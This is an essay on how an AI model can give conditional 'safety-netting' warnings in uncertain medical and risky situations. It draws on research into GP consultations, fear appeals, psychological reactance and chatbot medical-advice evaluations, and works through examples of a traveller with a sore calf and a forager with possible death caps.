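A family doctor often can't tell whether a patient's new cough will clear up or turn out to be serious. She may tell the patient that it's probably a virus, but that they must come back straight away if they cough up blood. Her firm instruction doesn't conflict with her tentative diagnosis, because the instruction applies only if a symptom appears that makes a serious illness more likely.

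A conditional warning is advice such as "if this happens, do that". Doctors use a version called safety-netting, in which they tell patients what to watch for and when to return while the diagnosis is uncertain. This kind of warning suits the traveller with the sore calf quite well, but it would be dangerous to give the forager one instead of saying "don't eat these".

### Why family doctors need it

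Most visits to a family doctor, or GP, end without a definite diagnosis, according to *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022). Patients often come early, when a minor illness and a serious one can look the same. Most serious diseases are rare among them, and few GPs have an X-ray machine on site. Sending everyone to a specialist would overwhelm hospitals and put many healthy people through needless tests, some of them harmful.

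GPs often wait to see whether symptoms go away, which they call the test of time. This is risky if the patient doesn't know what the doctor is waiting for. The risk applies even to sore muscles and joints. Horler, Leydon and Roberts (2025) point out in *Health care professionals' communication of safety-netting advice to patients with musculoskeletal conditions* that some serious diseases, including cancer, can look like a muscle or joint problem in their early stages.

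Roger Neighbour introduced the term "safety-netting" in *The Inner Consultation* (1987), his book on how doctors should consult. He wanted doctors who had reached a provisional diagnosis to ask themselves what they expected to happen if they were right, how they would know if they were wrong, and what they would do then.

Neighbour's questions were for the doctor, but the answers are also useful to the patient. In *Patients’ and clinicians’ views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice*, Fernholm, Wannheden and colleagues (2023) write that a doctor giving this advice should admit that the diagnosis is uncertain, describe how the illness is expected to develop, name the symptoms to look out for, and explain when and how to get help.

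Safety-netting advice, such as "come back if it's no better in two weeks", requires the patient to decide whether the condition for returning has been met. A planned follow-up doesn't, because the patient is due back either way.

### Why the instruction can be firmer than the diagnosis

Suppose the traveller's flight leaves tomorrow evening. As before, there is a 10% chance of a clot in the leg, and one clot in ten leads to disaster on the flight. Suppose also that the calf will swell before the flight in 70% of people with a clot and 20% of people with a strain (these two rates are invented).

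| What the traveller sees | Share of travellers | Chance of a clot | Chance of disaster on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Everyone | 10% | 1% |
| The calf swells | 25% | 28% | 2.8% |
| The calf doesn't swell | 75% | 4% | 0.4% |

The threshold for a firm "don't fly" was about 1.5%. Today's estimate is below that, but the assistant can already work out that a swollen calf would raise it above the threshold. It can therefore say now, "If your calf swells up, don't get on the plane," which is useful because the traveller may never come back to ask. The warning doesn't exaggerate, because the firm part is based on the 28%, not the 10%.

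The condition also reduces false alarms. If the assistant told 100 such travellers not to fly, 90 of them would give up the trip over a strain. The conditional warning stops 25, of whom 18 have only a strain. But it misses three of the ten clots, so it isn't safe to rely on the swelling alone if the traveller can easily get a scan.

### What doctors say to patients

In *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019) studied recordings of 318 consultations with 23 GPs in the west of England. The GPs gave safety-netting advice in 64.5% of the consultations, but for only 46.3% of the problems they discussed. The rate for individual GPs ranged from 18.2% of problems to 89.5%. The GP had planned some follow-up for 70.8% of the problems without this advice, so leaving it out wasn't always careless.

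When GPs did give advice, it was often vague. The researchers counted advice as specific if it named a new symptom, such as chest pain, or set a time limit, and 47.2% of the 390 pieces of advice met that standard. The rest were more like "any problems, let me know", which tells patients little, since they can contact their GP anyway. GPs were especially vague as the consultation was ending. They also described how the illness was likely to develop for only 22.9% of problems, so many patients who heard "come back if it doesn't get better" weren't told how long getting better should take.

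Only 15.6% of the GPs' instructions contained a firm word such as "must" or "should", but some instructions were very firm. One GP told a patient not to wait until the next day if they started to feel really bad: "I am telling you now you need to call somebody straight away."

A more recent study is closer to an assistant's situation, because the doctors couldn't see or touch the patient. In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026) analyzed 96 calls with 20 GPs. The table compares these calls with the earlier recordings and with a study of hospital doctors responding to written cases.

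| | GPs, mostly on video, 2014–15 | GPs by telephone, 2023–24 | Hospital doctors, written cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations or cases with advice | 64.5% | 60.4% | 72.2% |
| Advice with something specific in it | 47.2% | 64.5% | 87.2% |
| Advice with no time for acting | 77.7% | 64.5% | 85.9% |
| Advice with strong wording | 15.6% | 23.7% | 47.4% |

The hospital figures come from Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*. They gave 36 doctors three cases in which the diagnosis was uncertain and asked what they would tell the patient. The doctors gave safety-netting advice 78 times, but openly acknowledged that the diagnosis might be wrong in only 14 of those instances. Twelve of the 14 concerned a man with chest pain. In another case, only one doctor told a man with a severe headache that he had a small chance of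 bleeding around the brain.

The instructions also varied for the same patient. One doctor would have told the man with chest pain to "pop to your GP if you are concerned", while another would have told him to phone an ambulance if the pains didn't subside.

In the GP recordings, doctors communicated uncertainty about 46.1% of problems, a much higher rate than Cox and colleagues found. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) reports that the count included indirect statements such as "I think it's x", while Cox and colleagues looked for something more explicit. The doctors in the Cox study were also speaking to an interviewer about invented patients, so they may behave differently at work.

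Several of the hospital doctors didn't mention the uncertainty because they didn't want to frighten people or bring them back for needless tests. Patients may see this differently. *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult* reports interviews with 20 British patients whose symptoms could have meant lung cancer but probably didn't. Vague advice could seem dismissive and delay a return visit, and not understanding the GP's plan could worry patients.

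The doctor's wording may also matter. Friedemann Smith and colleagues report research in which parents reacted better when a doctor named the most likely illness and the alternatives than when the doctor only expressed uncertainty. That would favor telling the traveller "this is most likely a strain, but it could be a clot" over "I'm not sure what this is".

A few of the hospital doctors mentioned cancer because it would worry the patient. One called this "a bit cheeky" but did it with patients who seemed unlikely to return. An assistant can honestly name the disease it is worried about, and it should, because a traveller who has never heard of clots won't see why a swollen calf matters. But it shouldn't make the clot sound more likely than it is.

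### Whether it protects patients

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety-netting prevents harm. Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents, only two of them randomized trials. Their realist review aimed to explain how safety-netting works, for whom and in what circumstances, rather than measure how well it works. Its 15 recommendations draw heavily on interviews and on the judgment of a panel of professionals and patients. Cox and colleagues also conclude that little evidence shows safety-netting improves patients' outcomes, and in 2026 the telephone study's researchers were still calling for someone to measure those outcomes.

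Trials are difficult because so many guidelines recommend safety-netting that an ethics committee might object to withholding it. Researchers could instead compare better advice with the usual advice. Comparing patients who got the advice with patients who didn't would be misleading, because GPs gave it for 53.2% of acute problems and 35.2% of chronic ones. If the patients who got it did worse, that might only mean they were at greater risk to begin with.

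Some indirect evidence comes from patients whose cancer was found late. They have described earlier visits in which the doctor gave no other possible explanation for the symptom and no advice about what to do if it persisted. Their accounts fit the idea that better advice would have helped, but these are memories of cases that went badly, and many other patients may have had equally poor advice and been fine.

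In the telephone study, 27 of 28 clinicians thought conditional warnings were important and good for patients. But 15 of the 28 said they gave them as much for legal protection as for the patient's sake, so the warnings' popularity with clinicians isn't very strong evidence that they work. The better argument is that giving one takes little time, and that a patient who doesn't know which symptoms are dangerous can't act on them.

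Patients also have to remember the advice. Of 55 patients who had received it by telephone and answered a question about it, 69.1% recalled getting some. But 37.1% of 35 patients who hadn't received any also said they had, which suggests that some people assume their doctor must have given it.

### The traveller's calf

If the flight leaves tomorrow evening, the assistant could write:

> "This is most likely a strained muscle, but a blood clot in the leg can feel the same, and I can't examine you. Since you'll be sitting still for hours, please see a doctor before you fly. A strain should start to ease over the next few days. If your calf becomes swollen, warm or discolored, or the pain gets worse, don't board until a doctor has ruled out a clot. The same applies if you've had a clot before or recent surgery. A clot doesn't always cause swelling, so I'd get the leg checked even if it looks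 normal. If you become short of breath, get chest pain, cough up blood or faint, get emergency help immediately. On the plane, tell the crew. Can you see someone before tomorrow evening? The stretches are below."

The assistant gives a mild diagnosis, with instructions that get firmer as the signs get worse. The traveller knows what to expect if the assistant is right, what would show that it was wrong, and what to do in that case.

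"See a doctor if you're worried" would be much shorter, but it would tell the traveller nothing new. It also makes the traveller's feelings the test, so a calm person with a clot may board the plane and an anxious person with a strain may go to the doctor. The traveller asked for stretches, so they probably aren't very worried, and this warning gives them no reason to be.

"Go to hospital now" is the right advice if the traveller is short of breath. If a sore calf is the only symptom, the same advice sends nine people with strains to an emergency department for every one with a clot. A traveller who decides it's an overreaction is also left with no other guidance. The longer reply still helps someone who ignores the first request, because they know which symptoms should make them change their mind.

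The reply also asks for a check before any signs appear because, on the earlier numbers, that is better than waiting for them. Compared with cancelling, flying unchecked is worth −1, scanning first is worth 85, and getting a scan only when the calf swells is worth about 61. The conditional warning is far better than nothing, but checking everyone is better still because a scan reduces the value by only 5. Waiting for the swelling would be best only if that reduction were more than about 36, over a third of what the trip is worth.

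The figure of 61 also depends on travellers following the warning. If half of those whose calf swells board without a scan, it drops to about 30.

### When waiting for a sign is a mistake

A conditional warning is useful only if the danger produces a sign early enough to prevent the harm and the person can act on it. "If you feel ill after eating these, go to hospital" fails that test for the forager, because someone who has eaten death caps usually feels well for at least six hours, by which time the body has absorbed much of the poison. The vomiting and diarrhea may then stop for a day or so while the liver gets worse.

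The forager could also draw the wrong conclusion from feeling well. People often hear "if" as "only if", so "go to hospital if you feel sick" can suggest that feeling well means being safe. A forager who eats at seven and feels fine at bedtime might give the leftovers to someone else.

The assistant has to object before the meal. If a forager insists on eating, it can add a conditional warning, such as "If you get stomach pain or diarrhea in the next day or so, go to hospital at once, even if you start to feel better." That warning might save the forager's life, but the assistant should still advise against eating just as strongly. Anyone who realizes after the meal that the mushrooms may have been death caps should get medical help without waiting to feel ill.

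A condition that the forager can check before cooking is more useful, such as "If there's a sac at the base of the stem, throw them all away." But a missing sac doesn't prove the mushrooms are safe, because it may have stayed in the ground.

Whether a warning to watch for symptoms works depends on what the person can do when they appear. A traveller who notices a swollen calf at home can see a doctor, but one who notices it over the Atlantic can only tell the crew. If boarding has already started, the assistant can't rely on signs that may appear during the flight, so it should urge the traveller to get the leg checked first and admit that this may mean missing the plane.

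A conditional warning suits the would-be potter better than the forager. Suppose the potter, who has $14,000 saved and loses $2,000 a month, would need about three months to find another job. They need to start looking after four months, when they have $6,000 left. "If your savings fall to $6,000, start applying for jobs" leaves them free to try pottery and gives them a clear sign while they still have time to act. They can also choose a different figure, so the assistant doesn't have to decide how much security they should want.

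| Warning | Is there an early sign? | Is there time to act? | Can the person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you feel ill after eating these, go to hospital" | No | Often not enough | Usually |
| "If your calf swells before the flight, don't board until it's checked" | Often | Yes | If a doctor is available |
| "If your calf swells during the flight, get it checked" | Often | Perhaps not | Not until landing |
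| "If your savings fall to $6,000, look for a job" | Yes | About three months | If there are jobs |

This doesn't work for everything the potter might lose. Someone who comes to regret the move after fifteen years may have had no early sign of it, and may by then be unable to return to the old career.

Some people need help to act on a warning, even when the sign is clear and they have plenty of time. The Swedish physicians whom Fernholm and colleagues interviewed doubted that older patients with several illnesses and many medicines should have to monitor themselves. They preferred to book another visit or, if in doubt, admit the patient for observation. The patients in the study suggested involving family or friends. An assistant could ask whether the traveller is flying with someone who could look at the leg.

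### An assistant in place of the doctor

Like an assistant, a GP on the telephone can't feel whether a patient's calf is warm. GPs on the telephone gave safety-netting advice about as often as GPs who could examine the patient. But in five of the calls without such advice, the GP arranged to see the patient in person the same day, which an assistant can't do.

The lack of follow-up is probably a bigger problem than the lack of an examination. In the 2019 study, about nine in ten pieces of advice were to return to the same practice, and the doctor often promised to look again. The traveller can return to the chat, but the assistant won't be able to scan the leg.

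This makes an assistant more like an emergency doctor than a family doctor. In the Swedish study of nine physicians and eight patients or carers, the family doctors tended to prefer booking a follow-up over relying on the patient's judgment. The emergency doctors couldn't book one, so they depended more on advice. Cox and colleagues argue that hospital doctors have a particular duty to explain uncertainty clearly because they may never see the patient again. That argument applies at least as strongly to an assistant.

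Software could help with some of this. Existing tools send patients reminders and alert a doctor when someone hasn't returned on time. Black, Bhuiya and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety*, found two evaluations of one such tool for cancer. One reported that more cancers were detected in areas that used it, but the other, an independent one, found limited evidence of improvement. An assistant with a reminder function could message the traveller at noon the next day to ask about the calf, but nobody would phone if the traveller didn't answer.

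The assistant also doesn't know what care the user can reach. Both groups of Swedish doctors thought the right advice depended heavily on this. "See your doctor tomorrow morning" is useless to someone who has no doctor or is in a foreign city on a Sunday. That's why the assistant asks the traveller whether they can see someone in time. If they can't, the assistant can help them look for an urgent care clinic or a nurse's telephone line.

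In other ways, the assistant has an advantage. GPs give such advice badly partly because they are short of time, while an assistant can answer questions for as long as the traveller likes. The assistant's advice is also in writing, whereas GPs sent written advice after only four of the 96 telephone consultations. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend giving patients something to reread but add that it is no substitute for talking the advice through, and in a chat the user can do both.

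They also recommend inviting patients to return even if their symptoms haven't changed, because some people fear being seen as time-wasters. An assistant can easily include "It's fine to go back if it still hurts". It could also check that the traveller has understood. In *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, a group of Swedish patients, carers and clinicians suggested asking patients to explain the plan in their own words. "So what will you do if your calf swells tomorrow?" might sound a little didactic, but it would show whether the traveller had read the advice that came after the stretches.

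Unlimited space can make the advice worse. GPs in the 2019 study named an average of 1.8 conditions per piece of advice, while ChatGPT's reply about dizziness listed a dozen symptoms to call 911 about. The reply to the traveller also lists quite a few signs, but it sorts them by what to do, so the traveller only has to remember not to board if the leg gets worse and to treat trouble breathing as an emergency.

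### Testing the advice that models give

Researchers have started to include safety-netting when they grade chatbots. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. They rated safety-netting as complete if the reply stated the signs that should prompt the patient to seek more help, how urgently to seek it, and any relevant limits on self-care. They rated it as partial if the signs or next steps were vague, and absent if the reply didn't explain what to do if things got worse.

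Doctors judged 88.0% of ChatGPT's replies clinically acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini's and 74.0% of Grok's. A reply could pass with incomplete safety-netting (advice about when to seek further help) as long as it included the essential warning signs and met the other requirements, so these figures don't show how often the safety-netting was complete.

When a reply contained several conditional instructions, Xiao and colleagues' graders sensibly judged its urgency only by the advice that fitted the symptoms the patient had already described. Suppose someone says they can't finish a sentence without gasping, and the chatbot tells them to rest at home but call an ambulance if breathing becomes difficult. The condition has already been met, so the warning doesn't make up for the advice to rest. On the high-risk questions, the recommended care wasn't urgent enough in 8% of ChatGPT's replies, 16% of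 Gemini's and 22% of Grok's.

Graders can also make the opposite mistake of reducing a reply to one level of urgency, as they did with the prose replies in the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. This discards the conditional part, which may be what gets the patient to hospital.

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, researchers rated 908 replies from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 to real patients' questions on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice. The scale roughly measures how forceful a referral is, but a forceful referral can still fail to tell the patient which changes to watch for.

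Researchers could compare chatbot replies directly with what GPs say by applying the tool that Edwards and colleagues developed for GPs. It records whether the advice is specific, how many signs it lists, what the patient should do and how soon, and how strongly the doctor puts it. In their tests, two people using the tool agreed 88% of the time on average. Researchers would still need to find out whether users act on the chatbot's advice.

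An assistant may also need to ask questions before giving a conditional warning. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), doctors scripted four conversations that begin with a harmless-sounding complaint and reveal the danger later. In one, a user with a stomach ache turns out to be 60, to have pain in the upper abdomen, and to be planning to drink alcohol and sleep. By the doctors' standard, a safe assistant asks about signs of heart and abdominal emergencies before giving any advice, and advises against drinking and sleeping it off. A conditional warning, such as to call for help if the pain gets worse, would be of little use to someone who was drunk and asleep.

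## When forceful warnings backfire

A warning can be forceful because it describes something frightening, such as liver failure, or because it gives orders, as in "you must not eat these". Psychologists have mostly studied the two separately. Frightening content usually makes people slightly more willing to follow advice, especially if following it would clearly remove the danger. Orders tend to make people angry and argumentative, and an assistant can be firm without giving orders.

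"Backfire" also has two meanings. Suppose 10 in 100 foragers would throw their mushrooms away without any warning, and 30 would do so after a soft one. If only 20 throw them away after a firm warning, that is reduced persuasion, since the soft warning would have worked better. If only 5 do, that is a true reversal, and the assistant would have done better to say nothing. In both cases *r*, the extra share of people whom a firm warning persuades compared with a soft one, is negative.

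### Frightening content

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach's *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (1953) reports the classic experiment on fear, in which American high school students heard one of three illustrated talks on dental hygiene. The mildest hardly went beyond tooth decay, while the most frightening warned of infections that could lead to blindness. A week later, the net share of students who had moved towards the recommended habits was 36% after the mildest talk and 8% after the most frightening. Students who had heard an unrelated talk showed no net change. Fear had reduced persuasion, but there was no sign that it had moved students away from the recommended habits overall.

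Janis and Feshbach thought that frightened people defend themselves against the message. Simpson (2017) explains in *Appeal to fear in health care* that such people might stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or play down the threat.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), is meant to predict when forceful warnings will backfire. According to the model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both deal with the danger by following the advice. The rest deal with their fear instead, often through denial. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives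 the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely.

The forager can act on the warning, since anyone can throw away a basket of mushrooms. A traveller who reads "this could be a fatal clot" at the boarding gate, with no doctor nearby, may have no workable way to respond. On Witte's account, that traveller might well decide it's only a cramp.

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. It compared people who got a frightening message with those who got a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior was 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

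Frightening messages worked better when they described the danger as severe and likely to affect the reader, and when they said that the reader could act or that acting would help. They also worked better for one-time actions than for habits, and in audiences with more women. A warning about one basket of mushrooms meets most of these conditions, but an honest assistant can't describe a 1 in 20 danger as likely.

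Contrary to some predictions, messages that offered no way of coping did no harm on average, and very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. This conclusion is about averages, since about 70 of the 248 samples had a negative effect. Some of those negative results are probably due to chance, because many of the samples were small.

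One of the largest negative effects, −1.57, came from 52 smokers in a 1966 experiment by Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts. Those who had seen the most frightening material about lung cancer were less likely to go for a chest X-ray. A frightening warning might also deter the traveller from having a scan, since a scan can bring bad news too.

### The dispute over fear

Simpson calls Tannenbaum and colleagues' conclusion curious. He objects that they combined attitudes, intentions and behavior into one figure, although people often intend to change and then don't. He also points out that they compared frightening messages with less frightening ones, not with other ways of changing behavior.

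A stricter analysis supports part of his complaint. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that measured behavior and varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it. Just six qualified, and in those, a more threatening message changed behavior only when people also had good reason to think they could cope.

Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues went further in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), arguing that the belief in fear appeals is false. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, Kok and colleagues weren't convinced by studies of frightening cigarette packs because those studies hadn't considered whether smokers felt able to quit. Several researchers replied that they had taken a one-sided view of the evidence. Benjamin White and Dolores Albarracín, who had worked with Tannenbaum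 on the large meta-analysis, answered that fear appeals do change behavior in laboratory experiments.

Research on cigarette packs shows why the two sides could disagree so strongly. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, combined 37 experiments and found that pictures did better than text alone on 12 of 17 outcomes, including intentions to quit. But hardly any of the experiments measured smoking itself. A 2016 trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues partly filled that gap by putting either picture or text warnings on the packs of more than 2,000 smokers for four weeks. About 40% of those with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text.

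An average gain like that can hide people who responded badly. In *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers’ Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings*, Romer, Peters and colleagues (2013) showed 3,297 smokers a cigarette pack with one of three warnings. The weakest was a line of text on the side, and the others added either a picture or a picture and an explanation. Stronger warnings made smoking less appealing to smokers in general, but they didn't raise the average intention to try quitting within 30 days.

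The average had stayed flat because smokers differed in how able they felt to quit. Stronger warnings raised intentions to quit among the most confident 36%. The other 64% either didn't change or became somewhat less likely to plan an attempt. This looks like a true reversal for the least confident smokers, though the evidence is modest. Romer and colleagues inferred it from a curve fitted to the intentions people stated after seeing a pack once on a screen, and even the weakest condition included a warning.

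A warning may not always need to reassure people that they can do what it recommends. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analyzed 158 comparisons between groups. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't mention it. Telling people that the action was easy, or that they were capable of it, made no clear difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). This second result is less secure because researchers had almost always varied the two kinds of reassurance together.

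Adding coping advice to a warning doesn't always help. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile different versions of an online course about unhealthy habits. Some saw only the dangers, while others also got practical tips on exercise, diet and quitting smoking. The tips had no significant effect on people's intentions to change. However, the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it is harder to persuade people to change lifelong habits than to heed a warning about one meal.

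The evidence on vaccines is similarly mixed. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies, 38 of which measured whether people intended to get vaccinated. Of those 38, 18 found a clear benefit from fear appeals and four found a negligible or harmful effect. Fear appeals seemed to work more often in non-Western countries, where 82% of studies found a benefit, than in Western ones, where 35% did.

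### Giving orders

Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) explains why people resist being told what to do. People believe they are free to do certain things, such as choose their own dinner. When someone threatens that freedom, people feel reactance, an urge to get it back. Brehm expected the urge to be stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat to it is greater. People can restore the freedom by doing what they were told not to do. They can also want the forbidden thing more, or turn against whoever forbade it.

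This theory doesn't require fear. In *American Graffiti* (1976), James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put signs in university toilets. Some read "Do not write on these walls", while others began with "Please don't". They also attributed each sign to a person of higher or lower authority. The stern sign from the higher authority attracted the most graffiti. Since the study mainly compared stern signs with polite ones, it is better evidence of reduced persuasion than of a true reversal.

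For decades, researchers inferred reactance from behavior because they had no good way to measure it. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a measure in *On the Nature of Reactance and its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005). They showed students messages about flossing or drinking, written in either controlling or milder language. The students rated how angry, irritated and annoyed they felt and wrote down their thoughts, and the researchers identified the thoughts that argued against the message.

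Dillard and Shen then compared several accounts of how these reactions fit together. The best one treated anger and counter-argument as parts of a single response, too intertwined to separate into a first and a second step. Controlling language made people feel their freedom was threatened, which led to more anger and counter-argument, and then to worse attitudes and weaker intentions. Stephen Rains combined about 20 studies in *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (2013) and found that the same account fitted best. His analysis is good support for the measure, but it doesn't measure how often an order is worse than silence.

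Frightening content can provoke reactance too. Alhabash, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements*, tested announcements that discouraged people from buying medicines through social media. Frightening announcements made people angrier than funny ones did, and more likely to feel that their freedom was under threat. Alhabash and colleagues also cite an estimate that a frightening campaign against sugary drinks would have been 17% more persuasive without reactance. If that is typical, warnings keep most of their effect despite reactance.

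A warning that annoys someone may still work. Moussaoui and colleagues describe a study of cigarette labels in four countries in which smokers who reacted more angrily were slightly more likely to try to quit. Perhaps a smoker has to take a warning seriously to get angry about it. An assistant shouldn't try to annoy the forager for that reason, but a grumpy reply doesn't show that the warning was useless.

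### Telling people they are free to choose

The simplest remedy for reactance is to acknowledge the person's freedom. Claude Miller and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages* (2007), using messages that encouraged students to exercise. Students felt less threat to their freedom when a message ended with a short postscript saying the choice was theirs. The researchers also found that concrete language held attention better than abstract language.

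Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had already tried something similar in an experiment published in 2000. They had someone ask strangers in the street for bus money, and about 10% gave some. When the person added that the stranger was free to accept or refuse, 47.5% gave money. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies supports this technique, although it worked less well when people could put off the decision.

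These results are encouraging, but giving a stranger bus money is very different from giving up food you foraged for dinner. The requests benefited the person asking, so people who refused lost nothing. Telling a forager "It's your decision" could conceivably make them take the danger less seriously. It seems safer for an assistant to say it after giving the odds and the advice than to open with it.

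Another remedy is to replace orders with reasons and recommendations. "I strongly advise against eating these" is as clear as "you must not eat these", and it treats the decision as the forager's. "Please don't eat these" is an imperative, but it is closer to the polite signs in the graffiti experiment than to the stern ones. An assistant can display its advice prominently and repeat it without using "must".

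### How often warnings truly reverse

Reduced persuasion is much easier to find than a true reversal, partly because many experiments lack a group that got no message. In one of the four unfavorable results in Limbu and Huhmann's review, Chinese students were less willing to get vaccinated after reading about the losses from refusing than after reading about the gains from accepting, but they might still have been more willing than if they had read nothing. In another, Chinese adults who saw frightening COVID-19 posters were less willing to be vaccinated than those who saw posters without the frightening content.

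| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Usual result | Signs of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Frightening messages with milder ones or none | Small benefit | About 70 of 248 samples negative, some by chance |
| Limbu and Huhmann | Frightening vaccine messages with other messages | Benefit in 18 of 38 studies | At most 4 of 38 studies |
| Romer and colleagues | Three strengths of cigarette warning | No average change in intentions | Among the least confident smokers |
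| Pennebaker and Sanders | Stern signs with polite ones | More graffiti on the stern signs | Can't tell |

*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a clearer case from work on vaccines by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues. They showed parents pictures of children with diseases that vaccines prevent, and the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The reason isn't obvious, but the pictures may have made parents think about sick children in general, including children they believed vaccines had harmed. The stronger belief didn't necessarily lead any parent to refuse a vaccine.

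These figures don't give a reliable rate, but true reversals seem uncommon. They are most plausible when people feel unable to act, or when the warning touches on something they already distrust. An assistant will more often face the milder problem of a firm warning that works no better than a soft one.

People are also bad at guessing which warnings will work. *Reactions to threatening health messages* reports that participants expected highly threatening health booklets to raise readers' sense of risk, but in the original experiments the booklets had lowered it. If a developer asks people to rate an assistant's warnings, the raters may prefer frightening ones that would be less effective for an actual forager.

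### When the warning comes from an AI

An AI system might provoke less reactance than a person, because it has no authority over the user and can't look disappointed. It could also provoke more, since many people would find it presumptuous for software to give them orders. The experiments provide only indirect evidence on this.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied a gentle kind of AI-generated warning. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser tool that checked the chatbot's replies with a separate language model. When the tool detected a problem, such as flattery or overconfidence, it put a small label under the reply, and users could click the label to read more. Users found the labels clear and not very disruptive. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in users' behavior.

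These findings slightly ease the worry about resistance, though the labels' results were disappointing. But users could ignore the labels completely, and the labels criticized the chatbot rather than the user's plans. A forager might react quite differently to an assistant that objects to eating what they gathered. The researchers also didn't test the same warnings from a human.

In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues compared how people respond to an AI and to a human expert, though they tested arguments instead of warnings. People discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system, and some of them thought they were talking to a human expert. The conversations weakened the belief by about as much in both groups, so people don't seem to dismiss an argument simply because it comes from an AI. They may still object to an order from one, because an order, unlike an argument, doesn't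 leave them free to make up their own minds.

There is older evidence that machines can provoke reactance. In *When Artificial Social Agents Try to Persuade People* (2011), Maaike Roubroeks, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden gave people controlling or milder advice about saving energy with a washing machine. The controlling advice provoked more reactance, and reactance tended to be stronger when the advice appeared to come from a robot character than when it was text alone. Current assistants converse far more like people than those robots did. That may be a reason for them to avoid "must", but it doesn't show whether people would respond better to "must" from a human.

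### Whether doubt makes people resist

An uncertain warning could provoke more resistance because it gives people a counter-argument. If an assistant tells a forager, "You must not eat these, although they're probably fine," the forager can easily reply that they're probably fine. The order sounds more authoritative than the evidence seems to justify, even if the advice is correct.

A warning that states its uncertainty could also provoke less resistance. Words such as "might" leave readers room to decide, and honest odds let them judge the danger for themselves. That may be why people in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment were more willing to follow advice that came with a probability, though that advice wasn't an order.

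Dillard and Shen varied the language but not the odds, so their results can't show whether doubt about the danger makes people resist forceful warnings. Researchers could test this by adding an order, such as "you must not eat these", to the mushroom experiment proposed earlier, which would vary the stated odds. If the order were less effective relative to firm advice at 1 in 20 than at 1 in 2, doubt would be making people resist.

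An assistant doesn't have to wait for the result, because it can give the odds honestly and leave out the order in either case.

### Rewriting the mushroom warning

Here is a warning that is forceful in most of the wrong ways:

> "You must not eat these mushrooms. Death caps will destroy your liver and you will die in agony. Anyone with any sense would throw them away immediately."

It gives an order, insults the forager and implies that the mushrooms are certainly death caps. It also never says how likely the danger is, so a forager who is fairly sure they're chanterelles can dismiss the whole thing as hysterical. The assistant could write this instead:

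> "I strongly advise against eating these. There's about a 1 in 20 chance that they're death caps, and one meal can destroy your liver. Cooking doesn't remove the poison. The photo doesn't show the base of the stem, so I can't rule them out. Throwing them away removes the danger. If you'd like to save the dinner, I can help you find an expert to examine them in person before you cook. It's your decision, and I'll give you the recipe if you still want it."

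The new version is just as firm about the danger. It puts the advice first and names the harm without dwelling on the death. The sentence about cooking answers an objection the forager might use to dismiss the warning. "Throwing them away removes the danger completely" is true, and it is the kind of statement that helped in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. The offer to find an expert gives the forager something easy to do that might save the meal.

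An assistant that asks the forager to reconsider should also promise to give the recipe afterwards. Otherwise the question may feel like a refusal, which threatens the forager's freedom more than any choice of words. The assistant gives up little by promising, since anyone can find a mushroom recipe elsewhere.

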